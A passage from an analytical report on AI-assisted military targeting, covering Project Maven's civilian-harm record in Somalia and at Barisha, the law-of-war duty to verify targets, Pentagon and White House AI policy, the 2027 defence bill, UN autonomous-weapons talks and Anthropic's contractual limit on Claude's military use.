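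Despite these problems, Shabibi's figures are evidence against the claim that Maven made the Somali campaign visibly safer for civilians. There were 2.4 times as many strikes, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total from rising, and the data show no fall. Maven might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would have caused, but nobody has published evidence of this. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no measurements to support the claim, which the Pentagon has the records to test.

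### The vehicle at Barisha

The attack on a vehicle during the al-Baghdadi raid at Barisha in October 2019 appears to be the only US strike with reported civilian deaths that anyone has publicly tied to a particular Maven detection. Most US surveillance that night focused on the compound, which may be why the people watching missed the vehicle that Maven detected.

The survivor, a 35-year-old named Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, had finished work at an olive press and bought coffee before helicopters hit them. Both friends died. Maven's role became public in 2026, in Manson's book, after the US military had rejected Barakat's claim. Anyone who investigated before then would probably not have known to ask what the software had detected.

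As in the test with the shepherd, Maven found someone people had overlooked. The shepherd was a reason to hold fire, but the commander at Barisha presumably saw an approaching vehicle as a threat to the raid. If Barakat's account is true, the three men would probably have been safer if Maven had failed to detect them. The published accounts do not show how long the commander had to work out who the men were, or whether anyone tried.

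### A study that could answer the question

An adequate study would need the following information about each strike since 2017:

- whether Maven was running, whether it or a person found the target first, and what the reviewers saw
- the rules in force, the rank of the approving commander, the type of mission and whether friendly troops were under fire
- the civilian harm, counted in the same way every time by investigators who did not know whether Maven had been involved

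Researchers would also need records of the recommendations that reviewers rejected and the attacks they called off because Maven had detected a civilian. Otherwise the study would include the Barisha strike but omit cases where the software had helped prevent civilian harm.

The US military introduced Maven gradually. It reached more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan. Researchers could compare civilian harm at sites that had the software with harm at sites that did not yet have it, in the same months and under the same rules. Commanders may have sent Maven to the busiest units first, so researchers should also check whether harm at those sites was already rising. On a smaller scale, they could compare harm from the unit at Baledogle when its operators had disconnected Maven with harm when they were using it.

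A study would need roughly 600 strikes in each group to reliably detect a rise like the one in Somalia, where the share of strikes that harmed civilians went from about 14% to 20%. Somalia had only 217 strikes in all four years, so the rest would have to come from the campaigns in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Researchers should report total harm as well as harm per strike, in case Maven also increased the number of strikes.

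Some of the records may be disappearing. The Pentagon has cut civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). According to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026), AFRICOM has stopped giving casualty estimates to reporters and calls the measure temporary.

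Congress already requires the Pentagon to report on civilian harm. In the report made public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two attacks in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Congress could require each entry to state whether AI helped find or rank the target, which would not reveal how the software works. To calculate how often strikes with and without AI harm civilians, Congress would also need the total number of each, including strikes that harmed no civilians.

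## What law and military rules require of the person who approves

No treaty sets a minimum time for checking an AI targeting recommendation. The law of armed conflict regulates the attack itself, so an officer has the same duties whether the target came from software, an analyst or a militia. Far fewer rules apply to the software. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy and the main United Nations talks focus on weapons that can attack by themselves, and most software that only recommends targets falls outside them.

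### The duties before an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties most fully. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take part in the fighting, and at military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. As precautions, Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. The attacker must also call off the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

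The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. A 2005 ICRC study lists the duty to verify as part of customary law. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but has disputed some details. For example, the protocol requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person or a school as civilian. The Pentagon long denied that customary law required this. Since July 2023, its law-of-war manual has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

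Software can help assess proportionality by estimating how many people are in a house, but someone still has to weigh those lives against the military advantage of that particular strike. Israeli officers described a standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect, which does not involve weighing each strike.

### An hour's check and a minute to do it

A protocol on landmines that binds both the United States and Israel defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Many states use the same definition for Article 57.

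Suppose software recommends striking the walled compound. Within an hour, an analyst could confirm what the compound is used for by ordering a new drone pass and reading the original reports, but the commander allows one minute. That may be all that is feasible if the men inside are about to fire a rocket. If nothing at the compound will change before tomorrow, only the commander's schedule prevents the longer check.

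Lawyers disagree about whether commanders must justify the time they allow for approving a strike. Those who favour wide discretion for commanders point out that military considerations include surprise, tempo and the safety of troops. Under the Pentagon's manual, a precaution may not be feasible if it would endanger the mission or the attacker's own forces. The wording of Article 57 supports Human Rights Watch's view that self-imposed time pressure is no excuse, because the duty to take feasible precautions falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. A general who gives an officer one minute to decide may therefore have failed in that duty, even if the officer did everything feasible in that minute.

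In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing called the duty "high but not absolute". It said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets, so the duty starts well before the final approval. But it added that a few failures do not prove precautions inadequate if those precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases. A commander with 990 correct targets out of 1,000 could rely on that passage, but it would help less if the commander had read that the other ten targets came from records marked as out of date.

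Sources also disagree about whether reading the software's output counts as verification. Villar's objection to ready-made target profiles implies that it does not when the target is ambiguous. Dorsey and Bo trace the problem to earlier stages of the targeting cycle, arguing that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain people in legally significant decisions or even exclude them.

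But no rule requires a person to verify a target by eye. If software can spot a child whom analysts would miss, a commander who has it but doesn't use it may be failing to do everything feasible. The software's output is one piece of evidence and deserves as much weight as testing supports. If a second source is available in time, ignoring it is hard to justify under the "everything feasible" standard.

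### Who answers for a mistake

Courts judge a commander by the information available at the time. The classic case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. US judges at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because he could honestly have believed the destruction was necessary. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a stricter test in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. It judged proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available.

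For an AI recommendation, this means asking what the officer knew about the system. An officer whose superiors said the software checked the age of its data has a better defence than one who had seen it miss old records. An officer who clicked "accept" because everyone else does has a weak defence under the 2003 test.

Whether a mistake is also a war crime depends on the attacker's state of mind. The table shows how the main positions apply to an officer who approves a strike on a school after software recommends it as a naval building.

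| What the officer knew | War crime? | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| That it was a school with no military use | Yes | The state is responsible |
| That the record might well be wrong, but approved without checking | Disputed | The state breached the duty to verify if a check was feasible |
| Nothing of the error, after carelessly missing a warning | Generally no | Possible punishment for neglect of duty; the state breached the duty to verify |
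| Nothing of the error, after every feasible check | No | Lawyers disagree about the state's responsibility |

The dispute in the second row is over recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Additional Protocol I makes "wilful" attacks on civilians a grave breach, and the Yugoslavia tribunal held in Galić's case that "wilful" covers recklessness but not negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge, which most lawyers think excludes recklessness. After Kunduz, the US military likewise ruled out a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The UN mission found that the Minab strike "went beyond negligence", which puts it in the second row.

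Superiors can also be guilty if they knew or should have known that their troops were committing war crimes and did nothing. That rule requires an underlying crime, so it does not cover a general whose procedures led to many honest mistakes. No one is guilty merely because an analyst knew about the school, a data manager knew the record was old and a commander knew neither.

The state can still be responsible, because it answers for everything its armed forces do and nobody has to prove that one person had a guilty mind. It can't blame the software, since its own officers chose to use it. Lawyers disagree about the case in the last row. Some hold that an attack on a school is unlawful whatever the attacker believed, and others that an honest and reasonable mistake breaches no rule. A responsible state owes reparation, but victims have few ways to obtain it. The International Court of Justice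 hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and US courts generally refuse claims over combat abroad.

### When local forces supply the target, or receive it

If American aircraft bomb a house based on a partner's report, the United States is the attacker and still has the duty to verify the target. The report is evidence, and its weight depends on how the partner got the information and what it might gain from the strike. After Galkayo, a reasonable commander in Somalia would ask whether the people at the target were the partner's rivals.

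The partner may also be responsible. A state is legally responsible for the acts of its regional authorities, so Somalia would be responsible if Puntland officials knowingly supplied a false target. The Syrian Democratic Forces did not belong to any state, so only individual members could be held criminally liable.

A supporting state bears much less legal responsibility when the local force does the firing. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even a decisive part in training and supplying the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and in choosing their targets, would not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. The United States would also have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

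A state that gives targets to another state can be responsible for assisting an unlawful attack, but only if it knows the circumstances that make the attack unlawful. Some lawyers say it must also intend to help. The rule would cover an American officer in Wiesbaden who passed on coordinates knowing that they marked a block of flats with no military use, but it may not cover one who carelessly passed on the wrong coordinates. If the Ukrainian gunners had good reason to trust those coordinates, neither state might be responsible for the deaths. The ICRC's reading of the Geneva Conventions would narrow this gap by requiring states to use their influence over partners to prevent violations. The United States rejects such a broad reading.

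### What Pentagon policy covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It governs "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", as Breaking Defense reported, and does not ban any particular weapon. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

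Most of this does not apply to Maven, because Maven does not fire weapons. This boundary is odd, because the directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds and ranks possible targets for an operator to choose from, yet a program that does the same for many weapons at once on a headquarters screen is largely outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon treat AI-enabled targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a smaller update, while noting that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". A wider definition would have to cover software that proposes targets without also covering every military map and database.

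Policy in 2026 prioritized speed. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force, started a project on AI for battle management and decision support, and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. No update appears to have been published by early December.

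The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and to operate within the law, and it orders new testing methods. But its passage on commanders' accountability concerns censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention verifying targets. A classified annex may contain more. The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum and the guidance that came with it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw the estimates. This rule was one of the few in the United States aimed directly at decision support.

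### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon's separate policy on civilian harm applies whether or not a strike involves AI. The 2022 plan for carrying out the policy had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025, but had not fully completed any by the deadline.

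Some of the delay predates Hegseth. Fifteen parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign offices to lead the work until December 2024. After officials proposed major changes in February 2025, the committee stopped meeting, and funding ended for a civilian-harm database due to open in October. One regional command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff by March. Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals by April 2026.

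The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Command officials also warned that the cuts increased the risk to missions and to US personnel. The recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law remained unresolved because the Pentagon's policy chief rejected it.

Others put it more strongly. Just Security reads the report as showing that the Pentagon is violating both its own policy and federal law. Representative Adam Smith told Army leaders, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The inspector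 general's own wording is the safest to rely on because it is based on interviews and records from across the department.

The cuts also affect which checks are feasible. A commander with no civilian-harm team can truthfully say that nobody was available to check a target. If the duty to verify applies only to the final decision, having fewer staff reduces what the law requires. The state can't escape the duty by cutting the staff who check targets if it also covers those who organise the force. The committee on NATO's bombing supports this broader reading, though no court appears to have decided the point.

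The DoD Inspector General has also announced a review of the targeting cycle at Southern Command, which covers Latin America. Unlike the review of the 2022 plan, it could examine how staff check individual targets.

### The defence bill for 2027

Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would put Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop the directive's requirements by rewriting it. Cronkite News (2026) reported in June that the amendment, if it survives, would effectively override Trump's memorandum. Kelly voted against the whole bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

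The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the committee's text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to Kelly's. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, step in and take manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The text would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology elsewhere.

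The most useful provision for recommendations is the record of data and logic, which could show investigators why a site like the school at Minab rose to the top of a list. Whether this provision applies to Maven depends on how the final law defines the systems it covers. The text does not specify how much human judgement is "appropriate" for one target. The Pentagon's testing office, which would check the systems, faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

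None of this was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), dated 17 November, reports that the House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate failed to open debate on its version that month and had not returned to it. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If there is no final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and work starts again under Democratic chairs. Reed and Smith are in line to lead the two armed services committees, so the provisions could return in the next bill.

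### The United Nations talks

An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its final report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules by the halfway point of the convention's review conference in November (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

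The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it would be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Swiss radio and television reports cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

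The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both are partly right, since the talks now have a deadline and a product, but the countries most able to build these weapons have not promised to accept limits.

Even a binding treaty might not apply to AI recommendations, because the expert group's working definition, which Villar quotes, does not fit a system whose targets an officer approves one by one. The informal UN talks in June on military AI more broadly, where Human Rights Watch proposed its moratorium, covered decision support but produced no binding rules.

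### Anthropic's limit

Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that it must be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its strongest argument is that elected governments and their commanders should decide how to fight, and a company that can withdraw a tool in wartime has a say in that decision. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to attack without human control, and a supplier has some knowledge of its models' reliability.

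Puresource News, a weak source because it is an anonymous repost, reports that the administration called Anthropic a supply chain risk and cancelled all its federal contracts, but granted a waiver for the National Security Agency to use a more advanced Claude model. If that is right, the dispute was more about the terms of use than about supply chain safety. Anthropic challenged the cancellation in two lawsuits, which did not keep Claude in the Pentagon. A victory in court might restore Anthropic's right to compete for contracts, but it would not bind OpenAI, xAI or Google to the same limit on use.

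The White House memorandum makes such limits harder to keep. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

Villar objects that Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was too narrow from the start. She grants that it may have ethical value, but says it makes human approval look like the central safeguard. Claude was running inside Maven when the Iran war began, and the limit did not prevent the strikes because people approved them. It would have mattered only if the Pentagon had tried to remove the approving officer. To affect a recommendation like the one for the school, a contract would need different terms, such as a block on any target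 whose record nobody had checked against a recent image.
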